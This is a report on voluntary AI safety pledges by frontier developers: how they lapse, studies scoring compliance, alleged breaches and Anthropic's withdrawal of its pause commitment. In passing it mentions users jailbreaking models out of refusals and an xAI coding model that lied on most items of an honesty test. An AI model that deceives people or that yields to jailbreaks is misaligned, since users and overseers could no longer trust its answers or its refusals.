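# Renewed AI safety pledges and the reasons earlier ones lapsed

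## What AI safety pledges are and how they end

An AI safety pledge is a public promise about safety that no law required the developer to make. Here, "developer" means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These companies have promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results and protect the models from theft. They make some of these promises alone, in their own policies, and others jointly with competitors, usually at a government's invitation.

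Companies often make pledges on issues that legislators have left unregulated. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House, according to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). In the text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called them a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. An early pledge also gives a company some influence over the law that may follow. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company policies later became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

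A pledge can also take the place of a law. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

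The reasons for making pledges are more practical inside a company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional safety promises in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, described them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A promise to have certain protections ready by the time a model becomes dangerous gives managers a target to hire and budget for. It may also lead companies to compete on the quality of their protections, and it lets people who disagree about how soon the danger will come agree on what to do if it does. But Karnofsky wrote that, in the long run, voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

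### Company frameworks and joint pledges

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each company writes and interprets its own framework and can revise it whenever it likes. Anthropic's had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now includes a version 3.4.

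In a joint pledge, several companies accept the same text. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen companies went further the next year in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Someone other than a government can also bring the companies together. King Charles III did so at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and ten principles followed in December. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions participants from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, and says the aim is not to prescribe regulation.

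No signatory can rewrite a joint text alone, but any of them can stop acting on it. The two kinds of pledge are also linked. OpenAI (2023) presented its Preparedness Framework as another way to meet its White House commitments. The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

Part of what companies once volunteered has since become law in California. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards largely to them.

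### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies accept the White House commitments.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- November 2023: Four developers agree at Bletchley Park to testing before release.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
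- 15 October 2024: Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect.
- February 2025: The summit in France brings the deadline for the Seoul signatories' frameworks.
- 24 February 2026: Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles.

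### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated, stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

The standard example is a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer want to. A model that could advise as well as a human expert would give that expertise to anyone with access. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep knowledge of the field. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

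Two safeguards then apply. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both safeguards are needed because users can sometimes talk a model out of its refusals (jailbreaking), and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that produced those refusals. A developer that cannot provide both should neither release nor store the model. In practice this probably means halting development once there are signs that the threshold is close. Many frameworks therefore contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready.

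It is hard to know when a model has reached the threshold, because nobody can run the decisive experiment of having novices try to build and release a real weapon. Developers instead use substitutes, which range from laboratory work with a harmless stand-in to simple question-and-answer tests. Most of these are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably below the threshold, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by putting safeguards into force when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, rather than waiting for someone to show that it is present.

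Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025. Its threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed that threshold, but released it under the stricter safeguards anyway. Separate classifier models checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of such a large file. Anthropic kept the option of removing these protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

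Under an if-then commitment, a careful developer may stop while a careless one carries on. Many proposals therefore include an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its pledge in stated conditions, usually when a rival proceeds without similar safeguards. Karnofsky recommended such clauses for early voluntary pledges. Anthropic's first policy limited its clause to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund describe a much broader clause in the second version, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

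### How a pledge ends

A pledge has lapsed when it has ended in practice, whether those who made it broke it, missed its deadline, weakened it, withdrew it or let it fall into disuse.

- Breach: the developer does not do what it promised. Three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.
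- Missed deadline: the date passes and the promised thing does not exist. Mistral AI signed in Seoul, yet it appears in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* among the signatories without a safety framework.
- Silent edit: the developer changes the text and does not account for the change. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its 2026 policy without giving a reason.
- Announced withdrawal: the developer takes the promise back in public, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment in the same revision.
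- Use of an escape clause: the developer invokes its own exception, for example by lowering safeguards because a rival has none. Williams and Freund report no occasion on which Anthropic did so.
- Disuse after a change of government: the administration that brokered the pledge leaves office and nobody asks about it any more. The White House commitments of 2023 are the likeliest case.

Some of these endings are much easier to see than others. An announced withdrawal comes with a date and usually a reason, while finding a silent edit requires comparing two texts. Some edits are only partly disclosed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its versions and links marked-up comparisons for several of them, but not for version 3.0, a well-publicized rewrite that dropped the radiological and nuclear categories. Williams and Freund had to guess why these were dropped. They suspect that Anthropic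 had come to see those risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which would be a respectable reason.

Disuse is the hardest way for a pledge to end to establish. The 2023 commitments are now on an archived copy of the Biden White House website. This shows that the government that asked for them has left office, but it doesn't show that any company stopped testing its models or reporting on them. The commitments were to last until regulation arrived and had no expiry date, so a change of president did not formally end them.

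A pledge can be revised without lapsing. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and the Seoul signatories expected their approaches to change as the science developed. Some revisions only correct the wording. One of Anthropic's thresholds was AI doubling the rate of progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean either researchers' productivity or the overall growth of AI capabilities. The company specified the latter in version 3.1 of its framework. Other revisions add protection. In version 3.2, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company, to request outside review of its Risk Reports. These are periodic public assessments of the overall risk from its models, which Anthropic introduced in 2026.

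A case from October 2024 is less clear. Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its own policy. It wrote that the delay had allowed better tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reason is plausible, but three months is a lot to add because of a three-day delay, and the public lost a promise of more frequent testing. The sensible rule is to count a revision as a lapse when it removes or loosens something the developer had promised, however good the reason. By that rule, this was a small lapse, which Anthropic reported itself.

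### Four questions for a successor

A successor is a later pledge or version that covers the same ground as an earlier one. A diagnosis is a statement, in the successor or published with it, of what prevented the developer from keeping the earlier pledge. The industry has no agreed test of whether a successor deals honestly with its predecessor's failure. The sections that follow use four questions devised for the purpose:

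1. Does the developer name the earlier pledge and the change?
2. Does it say what prevented fulfilment?
3. Does it alter something that bears on that obstacle?
4. Does it say how a new failure would come to notice?

Developers have already accepted much of this. In the Seoul text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, signatories agreed to publish their reasons whenever their approaches changed, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing whether a company adheres to its framework. The third question goes beyond the Seoul text because an explanation gives little reason to expect a better result next time if the obstacle remains.

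Suppose a developer promises in January that, before each new model is released, an outside laboratory will test whether it can help with biological weapons. In June the developer releases a model that no laboratory has tested. In September it publishes a new pledge: "In January we promised outside testing before every release. We did not carry it out for our June model. Safety testing is complex, and we have learned a great deal. From now on our safety team can postpone a launch. We remain committed to openness."

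The successor passes the first question because the developer identifies the promise, admits the failure and states the new rule. It fails the second because testing is always complex, so complexity does not explain what happened in June. A passing answer would be that the laboratory needed three weeks but received the finished model four days before launch, and that the safety team had no power to move the date.

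Without that sentence the third answer fails too, because a reader cannot tell whether the new power to postpone a launch would help. It would help if the problem was short notice, but not if the developer had never hired a laboratory. The developer answers the fourth question only with its commitment to openness, which gives nobody anything to check. That answer would pass if the laboratory published the dates on which it received each model and finished testing it, because anyone could then see a missing or late test.

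A successor pledge can pass this test and still be weak, so its strength should be judged separately from its candour. In its October 2024 note, Anthropic answered the first three questions well by identifying the missed interval, giving a cause and changing the rule responsible. On the fourth, it offered mainly better internal tracking. The new rule was still looser than the old one.

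## How often pledges are kept

Nobody keeps a public register of AI safety pledges and their outcomes, so researchers have to go back to old promises and look for evidence of what followed. In the fullest attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found public evidence that the average signatory of the 2023 White House commitments had done about half of what it promised. This measures what companies publish about their conduct, which can differ a good deal from what they do.

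### Scoring the White House commitments

Sixteen companies eventually accepted the commitments: the original seven in July 2023, eight more that September (among them IBM, Nvidia and Adobe), and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments range from testing and security to research on social harms, with no definition of what would count as fulfilling them. Wang and colleagues therefore split them into 30 indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. They scored each company on every indicator, giving a one if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done the thing described and a zero if not, for a total of 480 scores. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

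The first commitment is a good one to work through. It concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what harmful behaviour they can provoke, and it has three indicators:

- Internal red-teaming: Amazon had described how its staff test its models by hand, so it received one point.
- External red-teaming: the researchers found no evidence that Amazon brought in outsiders, so it received zero.
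- Coverage of the risks that the White House text lists: Amazon had described repeated tests for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but nothing on whether a model could copy itself or what it could do with tools. It received zero again.

Amazon earned one of three points for red-teaming, or 33 percent. Overall, it satisfied 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7 percent. Because the overall score counts each indicator equally, commitments with more indicators affect it more. Public reporting has seven, while the promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws has two. If all eight commitments counted equally, Amazon's score would drop to 61 percent and the average company's to 49 percent.

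Under Wang and colleagues' own weighting, the companies' average score is 53.3 percent in the paper's results section, and the median is 50. The average is 54 percent in the paper's abstract and 52 in the abstract on the proceedings website, but the difference is too small to matter here. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

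The averages for the eight commitments are further apart than a single figure suggests:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
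| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top figure is inflated because many signatories make no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them the points by default. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was 83.9 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Far fewer had documented the measures most directly related to severe risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every kind of danger on the White House list, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection had evidence that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources.

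Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each satisfied one. The average appears as 17 percent in some places and 22.9 percent in others, entirely because of the score for Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir is among the eleven zeros in the text but has full marks in a table in the longer version of the paper. With Palantir at zero, the sixteen scores average 16.7 percent, which rounds to 17.

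The eleven companies did not necessarily leave their models unprotected. Some of them barely develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that companies have better reason to keep quiet about security than about any other subject. But they reply that at least one company publicly satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping a thief.

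### Why the early signatories did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. The second group had slightly less time to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better.

The individual scores support a similar conclusion. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and those six took the top six places with an average of 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, the same as several companies that signed later, so signing early did not visibly help it. The other six are all large developers with staff to do safety work and write it up. Forum membership also earned points directly,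 because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. That can account for at most 6.7 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and everyone else.

If the commitments mostly described what the leading companies already did, a high score isn't evidence that the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues did not try to measure the pledge's effect, which would be hard because nobody knows how much testing OpenAI would have done in 2024 without a promise to the White House. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

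### What the score leaves out

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. A company that tested its models rigorously but published nothing about it would score zero for red-teaming, while one with a mediocre testing programme could score well if it documented the programme clearly. If companies kept some pledges without disclosing it, the true rate of fulfilment would be higher than 53 percent.

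Other features of the method also raise the score. Some of the promises are so vague that almost any related activity satisfies them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Anthropic made no audio or image models, but received all four points for marking such content by default. If those points were excluded, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77 percent instead of 80. The default matters more for companies with lower scores. A company with 11 points, four of them by default, would fall from 37 percent to 27.

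The scores also depend on judgement, even though each item is marked only one or zero. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the group then settled the disagreements. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The ranking is probably sound because the gaps between top and bottom are so large, but a difference of three or four points between two companies means very little.

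A year after the original signing, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the safety work of AI companies, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly. On that view, half is too low a score for how well companies followed the wording of the commitments and too high a score for how well they served the purpose. His example was the bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws. The commitment to offer such incentives was worded so loosely that a scheme could exclude many problems with the models themselves and still arguably comply. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are among the flaws that matter most for misuse, but Wang and colleagues still gave all three companies the point for including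 AI systems in their bug bounties.

OpenAI's perfect score for red-teaming raises the same difficulty, because it records only whether testing took place. The company did test its models internally, bring in outside experts and cover the listed risks. But Transformer also recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process," and said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

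Stein-Perlman's objection about the value of the study's points is right, but it doesn't invalidate the study. He was talking mainly about the leading developers, and they satisfy most of the study's indicators too. The low average comes largely from the companies that trail them, which attracted much less attention after they signed.

### Asking the companies directly

In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the original seven signatories what they had done, for MIT Technology Review, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for outside testers. Their own scores agree with her findings on watermarking and rewards for outside testers. They differ on red-teaming, where the average score was low, and on public reporting, where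 it was fairly high.

A larger review of this kind followed the AI Elections Accord. In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 AI companies and social media platforms promised to limit deceptive AI-generated content about elections. Their eight commitments included assessing their models for the risk, detecting and labelling such content, working with civil society and telling the public what they were doing. The accord addressed a narrower harm than most AI safety pledges do, but like most of them it was a joint text with no penalties and no auditor. A year later the Brennan Center, an American policy institute that works on elections and democracy, checked what the signatories had reported.

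The signatories had three chances to report their progress. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024. They could publish updates on the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85 percent of the signatories, or 23 of the 27, gave Warner some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Warner had no power to enforce the accord, but he got nearly twice as many answers as the Brennan Center, which suggests that companies' willingness to report depends partly on who asks.

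The companies that answered addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the eight commitments across the three occasions, and 75 percent in their replies to Warner. The quality of their answers also varied. Google told the senator about its election information panels, its spending on media literacy and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation, but didn't describe anything they did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative on content authenticity as evidence that it was helping other companies, but mentioned no specific contribution.

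The Brennan Center graded the companies generously. It took every claim as true, and where a company had answered more than once, it used the best answer for each commitment. It also left commitments that did not fit a company's business out of the result, which is better than awarding the points by default. Arm, for example, designs processors, so it did not need a policy on deceptive posts. Even so, the Brennan Center rated a substantial share of each company's commitments as only partly met.

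The signatories of the accord had promised transparency to the public, so a company that never reported had broken at least that commitment. This makes a failure to report stronger evidence of a broken pledge than it is in the White House study. The Brennan Center still could not establish whether the companies that did report were telling the truth. It also could not tell from the elections themselves whether companies had kept their promises. It found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but that could be because the companies did what they promised or because the danger was smaller than feared.

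### Grades from an expert panel

The White House scores stop at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a much more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and they could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across all six.

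Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

The reviewers based these grades on a standard of good practice, whether or not a company had promised to meet it. The grades are often quoted as evidence about broken promises, but a developer could keep every pledge it had made and still get an F because it had pledged very little. Only a few of the 37 indicators concern voluntary commitments, such as the one on the promises made in Seoul.

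Apart from the grades, the institute's main finding about pledges was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to specified danger thresholds. In some cases, they made a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat in particular had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The four companies ranked highest in the index, so a good grade for safety practice in 2026 did not mean that a developer had kept its earlier promises intact.

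Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The institute's position affects some of the scoring. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, so a developer can lose credit just for disagreeing with the institute about superintelligence. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

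This is a reason to be wary of the grades, but much less reason to doubt the finding about pauses. The companies' frameworks are public, so a reader who thinks the institute is alarmist can compare the old and new versions to see whether the promise is still there. Readers can still disagree about whether a company had good grounds for the change.

Mistral objected on other grounds, telling Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, whose weights anyone can download. The businesses that use such a model decide how to adapt it and which safety controls to add, and Mistral argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everybody is itself a risk. The complaint has some force, because one indicator is whether a provider stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is close to impossible once they have the weights. But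 Mistral could have answered the survey and published the safety framework it promised in Seoul while still releasing its weights, and it has done neither.

The index and the White House study both depend on what companies disclose, but they treat missing information about the protection of model weights differently. The Future of Life Institute left spending on this protection out of the index because companies so rarely disclose it, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the subject in and gave eleven companies zero. Non-disclosure therefore lowers a company's score only in the White House study. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful, which it lists as a significant limitation.

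### Alleged breaches since 2025

No one seems to have published a fulfilment rate for 2026. The newest evidence consists of individual cases, many collected by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the group, describes several of these cases.

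In the simplest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous in coding, where it acts with some independence.

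Arguments over whether a company kept a promise last longer when the promise contains no numbers. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators concluded that the wording was clear enough. No independent body was responsible for settling the question before the release.

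Google's case depends on facts that outsiders cannot see. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In the same month, the company released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for its Gemini 3 Pro model. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the new Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the release was safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the new Deep Think, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. Google may still have kept its promise if the additional evaluations were adequate, but the spokesperson's statement is the only public evidence of them.

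Cases like these cannot show how often companies keep their pledges. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its work leaves out pledges that companies quietly keep, and nobody has counted the total number of pledges. The cases do show that even OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies with the highest scores in the White House study, have faced disputes over compliance.

A new study like the 2025 one might also have less evidence to use. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations on the effects of their models. It found uneven progress in public documentation, while voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly provide for private disclosure. Private reports to a regulator may make companies behave better, but a researcher who relies on public documents would see only that there was less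 evidence, and would have to lower the scores.

### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Corporate climate targets have a longer record than AI pledges and are easier to check. A typical target states how much a company will cut its emissions and by what year, and many companies report their targets to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental disclosures.

Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, looked at 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020. The journal Nature Climate Change published the study in 2025. The outcomes were:

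- 633 firms (61 percent) reported that they had met the target.
- 88 firms (8 percent) reported a result that fell short.
- 320 firms (31 percent) had set a target, but the researchers could find nothing about its outcome in 2020 or later.

For every firm with a recorded failure, more than three had stopped mentioning their target. Finnair was one of these. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline's financial statements for 2020 did not mention the target that had fallen due. They contained two new targets, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. These successors fail the first of this report's four questions because they do not name the earlier pledge.

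Counting the firms whose targets disappeared could more than double the failure rate. Among the 721 firms that reported an outcome, 12 percent had missed their target. Shirley Lu, who led the study, also examined the emissions data of firms whose targets had disappeared. She estimated that almost two-thirds of those with absolute targets (cuts in total emissions rather than in emissions per unit of output) had missed them, according to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, which elsewhere mistakenly swaps the numbers of firms that met and missed their targets. If the same proportion held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 210 more would have failed, raising the overall failure rate to nearly 29 percent. This is only a rough illustration, since the estimate doesn't cover every type of target.

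The result also suggests how to treat companies that say nothing about their AI pledges. The White House study in effect counts every silent company as a failure. Doing the same with the climate firms would have been too harsh, because about a third of the silent firms Lu could check had met their targets. Leaving the silent firms out would have been too lenient, by a wider margin. The proportions may well differ for AI, because a company can have security reasons for saying nothing and most promises have no number that an outsider could check against other data.

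The 61 percent of climate targets met and the 53 percent in the White House study measure different things, so comparing them does not show that AI companies are slightly less reliable. Lu and colleagues counted firms that reached a single measurable goal they had set themselves, while Wang and colleagues counted parts of a text that the companies had agreed with a government. Most AI pledges also have no final year, so there is no set date when a missing result becomes obvious.

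Even the climate firms that recorded a failure were reluctant to discuss it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88. In 26 of them the firm acknowledged falling short, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing" the target. None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure, and the news media covered just three. The researchers found that the failures had no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings. Announcements of new targets, by contrast, received wide coverage, and rating agencies treated them as good news.

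The three firms whose missed targets made the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, had all admitted the failure in their own reports. Trellis adds that after the coverage, FedEx and Kraft Heinz shares fell relative to the market and both firms received environmental proposals from shareholders. Three firms are too few to prove that admitting failure caused the trouble, but none of the 320 firms that said nothing received any coverage of their targets.

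## How Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, and the reasons it gave

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained why at length, unlike the hundreds of firms that let their 2020 climate targets disappear without comment. Anthropic had not yet had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. It withdrew the promise because it thought it might soon face that choice and did not want to be bound to pause.

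### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

The first version, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic described both in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about models that capable. The pause commitment applied to every level, so the company had promised to stop if it lacked safeguards it had not yet specified.

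Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment but loosened many of the rules around it. Instead of running a fixed list of tests, Anthropic had to argue from the best available evidence that a model was well short of each threshold. Some of the loosening followed a review in which the company found it had broken its own rules. Besides the evaluations that came three days late, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Its tests in one area were also not designed to show the sixfold margin the policy required between current models and a dangerous one. The company judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The new version dropped the sixfold margin, with Anthropic saying that the science of testing could not yet support such a precise figure.

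Anthropic also broadened the escape clause. The original, as Williams and Freund note, was for an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could trigger it by seriously endangering the world. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total danger. In exchange, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

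Because several companies were close together at the frontier, that condition could arise in the normal course of business. The clause was in a footnote on page 13, attached to the rule about amending the policy. On the first page, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only that page would have missed that the commitment depended on what competitors did.

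Two smaller revisions followed in the spring of 2025. Anthropic had earlier promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built a model at the current one. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 as needlessly complicated, two months before releasing its first ASL-3 model, though it also added thresholds for models that would need more than ASL-3. In May, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic issued version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who can get access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic explained that the threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from jailbreaking than from theft by an employee. This argument is reasonable, but in both revisions the company relaxed a requirement just as it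 was about to apply.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares its wording on pausing with the old wording.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The general promise | No training or deployment of dangerous models "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" | The strongest safeguards are recommendations to the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
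| Stopping work | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations |
| A careless rival | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay, so no need for an exception |

Even the old text let Anthropic try other measures before pausing. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. It would also stop training anything equally capable until the security was in place. The company expected to need the harsher steps only rarely. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so by 2026 the open question was what it would do about ASL-4.

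In the new text, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. Neither situation is a close race against a careless rival, which Anthropic considered likely enough to rewrite its policy for.

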